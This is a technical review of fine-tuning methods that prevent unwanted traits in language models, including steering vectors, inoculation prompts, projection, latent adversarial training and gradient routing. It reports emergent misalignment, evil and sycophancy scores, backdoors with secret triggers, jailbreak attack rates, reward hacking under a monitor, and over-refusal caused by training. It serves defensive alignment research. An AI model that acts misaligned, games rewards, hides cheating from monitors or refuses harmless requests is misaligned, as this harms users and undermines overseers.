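Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose a prompt for it. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against sycophancy than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

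Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Grant and colleagues' measurements support this better for prompts than for vectors:

| Added during training | Cosine C along the evil vector | Loss on malicious answers before training | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
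| Evil vector, strength 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |
| Random vector of the same length | Still positive | 3.938 | About 90 |
| One of three evil prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 | About 87 |

The evil prompts lowered the loss and brought the cosine close to zero without flipping its sign. With the prompts in place, the evil vector gave the lowest loss at a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.75, which suggests that the prompts already supplied much of the shift along that direction needed to fit the data. But this can't be the whole mechanism either, because removing the gradient component along the evil vector left the prompts' protection about the same. In the one-epoch runs, the score was 1.2 before the removal and 1.1 after.

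Prompts did little to reduce an existing trait. In the model that started with an evil score of 91.7, the three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points compared with continued training, while the vector lowered it by 61.0. In a model that started at 34.3, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points on average, while the vector lowered it by 28.2. If the model already predicts the malicious answers well, a prompt can reduce the loss only slightly, whereas a strong vector creates a gradient that pushes the weights away from the trait.

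The number of prompts mattered most for preventing a new trait. One fixed prompt gave an evil score of 1.7, choosing at random from three prompts for each example gave 31.6, and choosing from ten gave 75.7. The average gradient looked similar with one prompt or several, so Grant and colleagues suspect that one prompt works better because it is repeated throughout training.

That repetition may teach the model to link the trait to certain prompts instead of preventing it from learning the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still gave misaligned answers when given harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant".

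Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that even prompts telling a model *not* to be evil could bring the trait back. They instead train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait and freeze it. They attach this adapter while a second one learns the task, then discard the first. Because the finished model never runs with the first adapter, no prompt can directly recreate the training condition. The same argument applies in principle to a steering vector.

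Riché and colleagues compared four existing methods across nine training setups and found that preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs. Their own adapters did better on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show by how much. Preventative steering also worked in two of three setups where a prompt couldn't reliably elicit the trait, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech.

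*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. One version reduced the rate of misaligned answers after training on risky advice from 0.49 to 0.21, but inoculation prompting did better on questions similar to the training data and about equally well on other questions.

### Harmless habits and stubborn traits

Adding an evil vector during fine-tuning can suppress the learning of other traits as well as evil. Grant and colleagues rewrote every malicious training answer in capital letters, so that the training data contained a harmless style along with the evil trait. A selective method would still let the model learn the capitals. They measured the evil score and the share of capital letters on two separate sets of questions.

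| Method | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| Vector, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 79.4% |
| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Vector, strength 9 | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| One evil prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| One of three evil prompts | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| One of ten evil prompts | 81.4 | 99.5% |

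The vector and the prompts follow nearly the same trade-off. With either one, eliminating almost all of the trait also means losing most of the capitals. The training recipe explains much of the apparent conflict with Tan and colleagues' Spanish experiment. On Spanish answers in capitals, Grant and colleagues' model kept 35% of the capitalisation under the Spanish prompt when the loss covered every token, and 92% when it covered only the answers.

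The vector failed most clearly on hallucination. Even at strength 9, it reduced the Qwen model's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation prompts reduced it to 60.7. The gradient had reversed strongly, so reversal doesn't guarantee protection. The vector had worked against hallucination in the follow-up on new facts, but that experiment used true statements and steered every layer. Grant and colleagues used data chosen to induce hallucination and steered one layer, so we can't tell from these two results which difference matters.

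Results also varied between models. With settings matched as closely as possible for their effect on capital letters, the vector lowered evil scores in Llama-3.1-8B from 90.9 to 55.8, and a prompt lowered them to 0.9. In Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were about equal, at 62.5 with the vector and 64.1 with the prompt.

Steering can also suppress a trait below its original level. The Qwen model was already fairly optimistic, scoring 77.7, and fine-tuning on optimistic answers raised this to 88.7. With the optimism vector added during training, the score afterwards was 67.5. Such a drop could be desirable for sycophancy but undesirable for a trait that is useful in moderation.

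### Choosing the strength, layer and controls

A good starting strength is the one that gives the lowest loss before training. The developer can add a harmless habit to a copy of the data, fine-tune on it at a few strengths around and above that value, and choose the strongest setting that preserves enough of the habit. At strength 1, the evil vector barely reduced the capitals but left most of the trait, so a developer who needs near-complete protection may have to use a higher strength and reteach the lost habit afterwards.

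A single layer about 70% of the way through the model is a reasonable starting point. Grant and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in the Qwen model and the same relative depth in other models. When they steered at layer 4, the cosine at that layer was similarly negative, so the gradient measurement alone is not a reason to prefer layer 20. A strength that works at one layer shouldn't be reused when steering at every layer, because the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream.

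Measuring the cosine before training can also help predict whether a vector will work. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient along the pirate-speech vector was amplifying and reversed as the steering strength rose, and steering reduced the trait score from 95.2 to 2.5. The gradient along the hallucination vector was attenuating even without steering, and the vector had almost no effect (99.2 to 98.5). Sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, because its gradient also began slightly attenuating, but its vector cut the score from 94.2 to 37.1.

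The basic controls are ordinary fine-tuning and steering with several random vectors of the same length. A vector for a different trait is a stricter control, and it can also reduce the trait being trained. The evil vector at strength 5 reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The cosines had predicted this asymmetry.

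The evaluation should measure coherence and the skills the data are meant to teach, and it should compare only scores from the same judge. When Grant and colleagues rescored the answers with a second language model, none of the significant differences between runs reversed, but the scores for evil were typically about 8 points higher.

Testing with more than one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation, is also worthwhile. Replacing the system prompt used in training lowered the steered model's evil score from 33.3 to 4.8, so much of the remaining trait depended on that prompt. Testing with only the new prompt would have made the protection look much stronger than it was.

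## Remove a direction during fine-tuning

Projecting an unwanted trait's direction out of the activations during fine-tuning is the opposite of preventative steering, but it can also produce a model without the trait. Researchers have tested projection mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data in a narrow domain makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

### Emergent misalignment

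Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples whose answers contained insecure code and never mentioned the security flaws. Nadaf recounts that models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and what the data imply about the author's intentions seems to matter.

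Studies usually have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

How often the effect appears depends on the model, the data and the training method. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late, when the models had nearly finished learning the task. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code gave 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. When it was trained on bad medical advice, between 21% and 29% of its answers were misaligned with either method.

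Nadaf contrasts two explanations for the spread. In one, the model treats the training data as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating and updates a general representation of that author, which affects its answers on every topic. In the other, weight updates that serve the narrow task happen to disturb other behaviour. If the first explanation is right, keeping the model from using its representation of a bad author should stop the spread.

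### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, which makes it misaligned, and compare its activations with those of the original model. They then get candidate directions from either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the differences vary most, or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick the directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept and fine-tune the original model with those directions projected out of the residual stream. They evaluate the result without the projection.

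According to Drake and Eberstadt, projecting out PCA directions reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. A practical drawback is that the developer has to produce a misaligned model before training the one they want.

Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version that uses a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They projected this direction out of the activations at late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. In three runs, 0.8% to 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% to 5.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.4% to 6.0% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code. In the first run, 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

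In Riché and colleagues' nine setups, CAFT did worse on average than preventative steering and inoculation prompting, though the margin is uncertain. Each setup requires the model to learn a desired trait that also generalises, such as answering in French, while avoiding an unwanted one. A method that limits all generalisation would fail this test, though it can look good when the desired behaviour is narrow.

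### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Before training any misaligned model, Nadaf chose the subspace to remove. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first answered a question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer back through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompts' descriptions of the writer.

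Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and found a four-dimensional subspace for each domain. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represents a reckless writer in a similar way across topics.

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the direction computed separately at layers 18, 24 and 30. Adding the main direction to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while 98% stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length at these strengths produced no misaligned answers.

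Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while applying the projection described earlier. The table also includes runs that removed the subspace only after training or filtered the weight gradients.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without projection; 27.5% with a random subspace |
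| Project it out of the activations only after training | 17.7% | 27.9% without projection; 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without the filter |
| Keep only the part of the weight gradient inside it | 11.5% | 26.7% without the filter |

With the subspace projected out during training, none of the 2,100 answers from three runs was misaligned. After a second epoch, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the projection, so the projection didn't just delay the problem. It also cut the rate from 25.9% to zero on a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports.

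The subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's default assistant character, so removing the subspace might have changed that character more generally. To check, Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace at right angles to the assistant direction, and the rate was still zero.

Projection after training removed only about 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Drake and Eberstadt also found a partial effect in a 32-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice, where removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. A trained model may express the trait through other directions too, or projection may have a weaker effect when applied only after training. Nadaf's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

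### Activations and weight gradients

The activation and gradient runs in the table trained different sets of weights, so their results are not directly comparable and don't establish that the subspace matters in the activations but not in the weight updates. Nadaf trained adapters on seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer for the activation runs, but only on the two kinds that write to the residual stream for the gradient runs. Both sets could produce broad misalignment, at 27.7% and 26.7%, so each intervention has a fair control of its own.

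The gradient result shows that misalignment can develop even when training can't make those two kinds of matrix write into the subspace. Frozen weights can still write into it, whereas projecting the activations removes whatever they write at the three chosen layers. To separate the effect of the method from that of the choice of which matrices to train, one could project the activations while training only the two kinds of matrix, or filter the gradients of all seven.

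The choice of subspace may matter too. Nadaf built a second subspace from the weight changes of three misaligned models and stopped fine-tuning from writing into it. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, measured as a difference in log-probability, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the statistical evidence was borderline, and the share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also made the model much less able to portray a capable villain on request.

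Editing the weights after training didn't remove the problem. Nadaf projected the original subspace out of a misaligned model's writing matrices, then added the misalignment direction to its activations at increasing strengths. The behaviour returned at the same strength as in the unedited model.

### Did the model still learn the task?

Nadaf decided in advance that a successful intervention should keep the trained behaviour within 5 percentage points of its usual rate. Instead, the rate at which the model gave reckless financial advice fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. The projection may have prevented broad misalignment by keeping the model from learning the task.

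However, the drop to zero isn't independent evidence of this, because Nadaf measured both behaviours with the same alignment score. Answers to unrelated questions counted as broadly misaligned if they scored below 30, and answers about finance counted as the trained behaviour if they scored below 50. An intervention that raises alignment on every topic will therefore make the trained behaviour seem to disappear. A model trained on harmless data kept 100% of its trained behaviour under the projection, but this result is uninformative for the same reason.

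The average coherence of the projected model's answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model wasn't generally broken. But Nadaf didn't test its general abilities or whether it could still play a bad character. It would also help to measure, without using the alignment score, whether the model learned other things from the data, such as financial knowledge or a style of answering.

Giving reckless advice may be part of the same trait as broad misalignment, in which case no method could remove one and keep the other. Insecure code is a better test because a judge can score the code's security separately from the model's answers in conversation. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the model kept the coding behaviour but also some of the misalignment. So far, none of these experiments has completely prevented misalignment while preserving the task.

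### Subtracting a direction can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. At three middle layers, they subtracted four times the measured difference between misaligned and aligned activations, then removed the intervention before testing. Averaged over three runs, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the 32-billion-weight model, the average rose from 19.2% to 28.4%.

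Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered the average rate in both models, to between 15.5% and 19.4% across the 7B runs and to 12.0% on average in the larger model. The increase therefore came from the particular direction, not from disturbing the activations in general.

Subtraction removes a fixed amount of the direction, so the weights can compensate by producing more of it, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. Projection removes the whole component however large it becomes, so producing more of the direction does not lower the loss.

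The four-weight network shows the difference. The activation h starts with 2 units of v, the output starts at 3 and the target is 5. With the downstream weights frozen, training the upstream weights until the loss is zero gives these results once the intervention is gone:

| Intervention during training | Amount of v in h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Add 3v | 1.5 | 2 |
| Project out v | 2 | 7 |
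| Subtract 3v | 4.5 | 8 |

Addition and projection both leave less v in the activation than ordinary training does, while subtraction leaves more. Drake and Eberstadt likewise suggest that the optimizer overcompensated for the subtraction.

They also argue that the effect of removing a direction depends on the training data. With insecure code, the misalignment direction is an easy way to lower the loss, but the model can learn the coding task without it. With bad medical advice, the answers are explicitly harmful, so the direction is part of what the model has to learn, and removing it leads the model to compensate. They conclude that removing a direction can backfire on openly harmful data.

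Their experiments don't separate this explanation from the difference between the two operations, because they projected the direction out during LoRA training on code but subtracted it during full fine-tuning on medical advice. Nadaf's projection prevented broad misalignment from training on openly harmful financial and sports advice, which suggests that the operation matters more than whether the harm is explicit. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on medical advice would test this more directly.

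### Why adding and removing can both work

The Anthropic researchers who introduced preventative steering suggested that projecting out a trait direction sometimes works as a form of it. If a model's activations start on the negative side of the direction, setting their component along it to zero moves them *towards* the trait. The model then has less of the trait to learn during training, as it does when a researcher adds the trait vector.

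Measurements by Grant and colleagues make this plausible. Before fine-tuning, their Qwen model's average position along the evil direction was −22.8, so setting it to zero would have shifted the model towards evil. Zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, so it doesn't necessarily mark the absence of a trait.

Casademunt and colleagues designed CAFT around a different mechanism, in which the model learns the task without using the unwanted subspace. Holding the subspace at any constant value achieves this, because its contents then can't vary with the input and no gradient passes back through it. However, they acknowledge that the choice of constant can also steer the model.

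They later tested the two mechanisms separately on the two models from their insecure-code experiments. They first projected the activations but let the full gradient through, as in the forward-only construction described earlier. This worked almost as well as CAFT in one model but no better than ordinary fine-tuning in the other. In the second model, projecting only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit, so the gradient explanation fits that model and the steering explanation fits the first.

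The four-weight network suggests why the forward-only variant might work in one model and fail in another. In the usual example, h starts on the positive side of v, and forward-only training raises the amount of v from 2 to 6, whereas ordinary training raises it only to 3. If h instead starts at (−2, 4) and the target is 3, ordinary training raises the amount of v from −2 to −1.5. Forward-only training lowers it to −3, because removing v raises the output from 2 to 4, above the target, and training then lowers both weights. With the full projection, the amount of v stays at −2.

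The forward-only variant therefore helps if setting the component to zero moves it further than fitting the training data requires, and hurts if it doesn't move it far enough. To see which case applies to a real model, a researcher could turn on the projection before fine-tuning and check whether the answers become more misaligned. They could also measure the gradient along the direction with the projection on, to see whether training would strengthen or weaken the trait.

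The gradient explanation doesn't hold everywhere either. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer, the model still learned the trait almost completely. The two groups found their directions differently, which may explain the different results. Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from changes that fine-tuning had already caused, so they blocked a route that training was known to use. The evil vector came from contrasting prompts, and training may reach the same behaviour by other routes.

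Nadaf's subspace also came from contrasting prompts, yet projecting it out prevented misalignment completely. This could mean the change to the forward pass produced much of that effect, but Nadaf didn't test the forward and backward effects separately.

Projection also differs from a penalty that only discourages the model from using a direction. Nadaf notes that when the Anthropic researchers tried such a penalty, the model learned the trait through other directions. The same could in principle happen with projection, though Nadaf saw no sign of it after two epochs.

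### Choosing between addition and projection

Preventative steering is the better starting point if the developer has a vector that reliably produces the unwanted trait in the original model. The vector doesn't have to match the direction that training would have used, because any vector that supplies the behaviour reduces what the weights need to learn. The developer still needs to get the vector's sign right and tune its strength.

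Projection makes more sense if an earlier fine-tune has revealed which directions carry the unwanted behaviour and the task doesn't need them. The developer doesn't have to choose a sign or strength, but still has to decide how many directions to remove and at which layers. A direction that also carries part of the desired behaviour is a poor candidate for removal, since the model can't use it at the chosen layers during training.

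The limited evidence doesn't support the idea that projection has an advantage when the original model can't yet show the unwanted behaviour, even though there may be no vector that produces that behaviour. Riché and colleagues tested three setups of this kind. Preventative steering worked in two of them, and CAFT did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods.

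If neither method is clearly preferable, a small trial can compare them at equal performance on the intended task. The trial should include the random controls described earlier and score the task separately from the trait. Subtracting the direction is not a safe substitute for either method.

Some alternatives don't require changing activations. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments, stopping training early avoided a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several changes to the training process and gets the best overall results from mixing in safety examples, chosen for having the largest gap between how well an aligned model and a misaligned model predict them. If the model is already misaligned, a little more fine-tuning may be enough. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*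 (2025) reports that this easily reduces emergent misalignment, but cautions that the result may not extend to other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

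## Train with swapped, perturbed or injected activations

Preventative steering and projection apply the same operation to every training example. Other methods compute a new value or vector for each example, which affects what the weights can learn. In the four-weight network, suppose the downstream weights are frozen, the target is always 5, and a researcher adds 3v to the activation on a random half of the training steps. Only weights downstream of the change can learn to respond to it. The upstream weights act before the vector is added, and the input doesn't indicate whether it will be, so they can't learn to offset it only when it is added. Training brings them to values that give an output of 3.5 without the vector and 6.5 with it.

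### Swap in an activation from another input

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which teaches a network to carry out a computation in prescribed steps. The researcher writes a small program, called a causal model, that solves the task, and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network. Each training step has four parts:

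1. Run the network on a *source* input and take the activation in one of the assigned parts.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, with that activation in place of its own.
3. Make the same swap in the program and note its answer.
4. Update the network's weights so that its output matches that answer.

The smallest example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden values, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1, and a positive output means true. The network already gives the right answer for all four inputs, but the researcher also wants h₁ to represent x₁ and h₂ to represent x₂.

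Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). The base run gives h₂ = 0.5 and the source run gives h₁ = 0.45. Pasting the source's h₁ into the base run gives an output of −0.05, which means false. The program takes x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so it returns true.

With a logistic loss, the derivative at the output is the predicted probability of "true" minus the target, 0.4875 − 1 = −0.5125. It passes back through h₂ into the base run and through the pasted h₁ into the source run. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from x₂ to h₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.551, and the weight from x₁ to h₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.501. The output weights and the bias also rise. After the update, the same swap gives an output of 0.13, and none of the 32 possible swaps gives a wrong answer, compared with 6 before.

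In a larger network, a weight before the swap can receive a gradient from both runs. No weights are frozen, and the network runs without swaps after training. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the program accurately summarizes how the network computes its answer, in the sense that matching swaps in the program and the network always have matching effects.

One test of IIT used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test grids put digits in positions where they never appeared during training. Ordinary training reached 99.1% accuracy on the training grids but 0% on the test grids, where IIT reached 93.9%.

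The network seems mainly to have needed training on digits in new places, which may explain much of this gain. The researchers also swapped activations between positions, for example from the top right of one grid to the bottom left of another, and without those swaps test accuracy was 0.09%. Cutting and pasting the images themselves, without changing any activations, gave 90.9%.

IIT has a clearer advantage when the goal is the internal structure itself. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, a BERT language model trained on recombined sentences gave almost perfect answers, but swaps inside it rarely had the effect the program predicted. With IIT, the answers were right and the swaps had the predicted effect nearly 100% of the time. IIT was much less successful on some other tests. In a navigation task, the IIT-trained network produced the exact sequence of actions in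 only 0.3% of cases that required a new direction of movement, or 14.7% when the researchers also trained it to predict the program's variables.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT to align a network with a causal graph for people with type 1 diabetes.

### Train the intervention and freeze the model

IIT changes a network to fit a program. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) keeps the network fixed and searches for a place where the program already fits. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the operation as translating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates and translating back. For a single direction u of length 1, a base activation b and a source activation s, the result is

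h′ = b + (u · (s − b))u.

The layers after the swap receive the source's component along u and the base's components in all other directions. The gradient travels back through these frozen layers to u, and the optimizer updates only u. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to the language model Alpaca and matches each variable of the program to a subspace of the rotated activation. The score is the share of swaps for which the program and the model give the same output.

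The "and" network shows how DAS differs from IIT. DAS freezes the network's original weights and searches for a direction u along which the same swap makes the network output true. The original swap, u = (1, 0), gives −0.05, and the best possible direction gives −0.049, which is still false. DAS would therefore find no single direction that does what the program requires, whereas IIT changed the weights until one did. A good DAS score is evidence about the model as its developers trained it, while a good score after IIT shows that the IIT training worked.

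*Representation fine-tuning* (ReFT) also trains an intervention on a frozen model, but its purpose is to change the model's behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, give the standard low-rank version. With one direction and full strength, it is

h′ = h + (w · h + c − u · h)u.

This intervention replaces the activation's component along u with w · h + c, where u, w and c are learned, so it needs no second input. In the four-weight network, u and w both start at (1, 0) and c starts at zero, so the intervention initially changes nothing. Training only c from there works like training the strength of an added vector.

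Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors, ReFT and LoRA to make Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights include a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, in their answers. For each concept, they used 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in one answer of each pair and absent from the other. For steering vectors, their objective uses the operations from the previous two sections. Adding the vector should make the answer with the concept more likely, and projecting it out should make the ordinary answer more likely. They also varied the vector's strength at random, which made training more stable. The objective beat earlier ways of training such interventions at all four model sizes. It narrowed the gap with asking for the concept in the prompt, but didn't close it.

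*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (ICML 2026) reported a further improvement on the same benchmark from changing activations at only a few prompt tokens, an idea taken from ReFT. The method learns a vector's strength along with its direction. For a given robustness to attack, it also preserved the model's general usefulness better than steering at every token.

### Perturb activations towards harmful answers

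In *latent adversarial training* (LAT), each training step contains a small contest. For each prompt x, the researcher needs a good answer y, such as a refusal, and a harmful answer ỹ. The algorithm alternates between two kinds of gradient step:

1. *Attack.* Freeze the weights. Add a vector δ to the residual stream and adjust it by gradient descent to make ỹ more likely. If δ grows longer than a set bound, shrink it back to the bound.
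2. *Defence.* Freeze δ. Update the weights by gradient descent to make y more likely while δ is present.

Both steps backpropagate through the same layers, but the first stops at δ and the second continues to the weights. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version with a specific harmful target for each prompt. Earlier versions chose perturbations only to make the good answer less likely, which protected about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. The 2024 method perturbs only the prompt's token positions, usually at four layers spread evenly through the model.

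In the four-weight network, suppose the good output is 5, the harmful output is 0 and δ has a length of at most 1. The activation is (2, 1) and the output is 3. The attack lowers both entries equally, with δ = (−0.71, −0.71), and the output drops to 1.59. The error in the defence step is then −3.41, so the gradient for the upstream weights is (−3.41, −3.41) instead of the usual (−2, −2).

If only the upstream weights are trained, the output reaches the target under attack, but without the attack it is 6.41. The network has learned to shift its output away from the harmful one even when there is no attack. The equivalent in a language model would be refusing harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues counter such side effects by also training on ordinary conversations, or by penalising changes to the model's predictions on them.

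Preventative steering uses one fixed vector and trains on whatever answers are in the developer's data, including bad ones. LAT needs good answers to train on, and it recomputes the perturbation for each prompt as the weights change.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training teaches the model to prefer refusing over giving harmful answers. The last column shows results for refusal training with perturbations added to the token embeddings and the residual stream.

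| | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| *Successful attacks:* | | | |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
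| GCG with many example conversations | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Training compute | | 1× | 9× |

The perturbed model resisted every attack at least as well as the one with refusal training alone, but its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers also tested embedding perturbations alone, and adding the residual-stream perturbations gave the best robustness on average. On that model, the full method needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial text instead. The researchers could still break the Llama-3 model with some handwritten prompts.

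Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove *backdoors*, harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They didn't need to know the trigger, because perturbing the activations can produce the harmful behaviour directly, and the model can then be trained against it. But LAT had a drawback here too. In one model, average reward on prompts without the trigger was 3.08 after training with LAT, compared with 3.56 after the same training without LAT and 2.64 before training.

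LAT has since become a baseline for newer defences. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives settings that others could start from, with 16 attack steps, a maximum length of 6 for δ, and four defence steps that update only LoRA adapters. Four weight updates therefore take about 20 forward and backward passes, five times as many as in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Route gradients to chosen parts of the network

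Gradient routing, the masking method of Cloud and colleagues, originally left all activations unchanged in the forward pass. The newer versions do change them, because they also train the network with some of its parts switched off.

The usual aim is to collect an unwanted ability in a few weights and then delete those weights. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Whenever the model had to predict one of 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" or "RNA", they restricted the learning in the first eight layers to 80 neurons per layer. After training, they deleted those neurons, repaired the damage with a little training on ordinary text, and tried to bring the knowledge back by training on two examples. The loss on biology text was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. The result hardly changed when they left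 the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted neurons held knowledge beyond those tokens.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of the weights instead of the gradients of the activations. The four-weight network shows one reason to do this. Suppose an example should update only the weights connected to the first entry of h. Detaching the second entry gives the intended upstream gradient of (−2, 0), but the downstream gradient is still (−4, −2), so the example still updates the second downstream weight. Masking the weights' gradients gives (−2, 0) upstream and (−4, 0) downstream. In a deeper network, detaching an activation also distorts the gradients of every earlier layer, which masking the weights' gradients doesn't do.

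On some of the data that the model should keep, Shilov and colleagues also set the deletable weights to zero in the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. After RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model, relearning took 50 steps. Using their method was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

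### When some of the labels are missing

If a developer can label all the unwanted data, leaving it out of training works well. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared this filtering with alternatives in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module beside the main network. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the data, and a single training run could provide every combination of subjects. But a simpler method, training on the general data first and then training a separate LoRA adapter for each subject, did equally well at every size.

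The advantage of routing appeared when half the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure remaining knowledge of the unwanted subjects as the share of ordinary training compute that would give the same loss. Routing reduced that share to 0.60. Filtering and the adapters both left it at 0.85, because the unlabelled examples taught the subjects to the main network.

Cloud and colleagues call the likely cause *absorption*. The labelled examples build useful features in the deletable part. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This is close to the vaccine explanation of preventative steering, except that trained weights replace the vector. The evidence is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted kind mostly updated the deletable weights, but Ward, Hu and colleagues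 didn't find a strong separation in later exploratory experiments with reinforcement learning (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

### Gradient routing in larger, already trained models

Ward and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking. They froze a trained model and gave it two adapters, one permanent and one deletable. A monitor flagged some of the attempts in which the model cheated. Flagged attempts updated only the deletable adapter, and all other attempts updated both. Flagging didn't change the reward, so the model got no extra reward for hiding its cheating from the monitor. In separate training steps, the model worked on a different task with only the permanent adapter switched on.

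They also had to modify the optimizer, because Adam's rescaling would have cancelled much of the difference in scale that the routing created. Their version rescales updates using the size of the gradient before routing.

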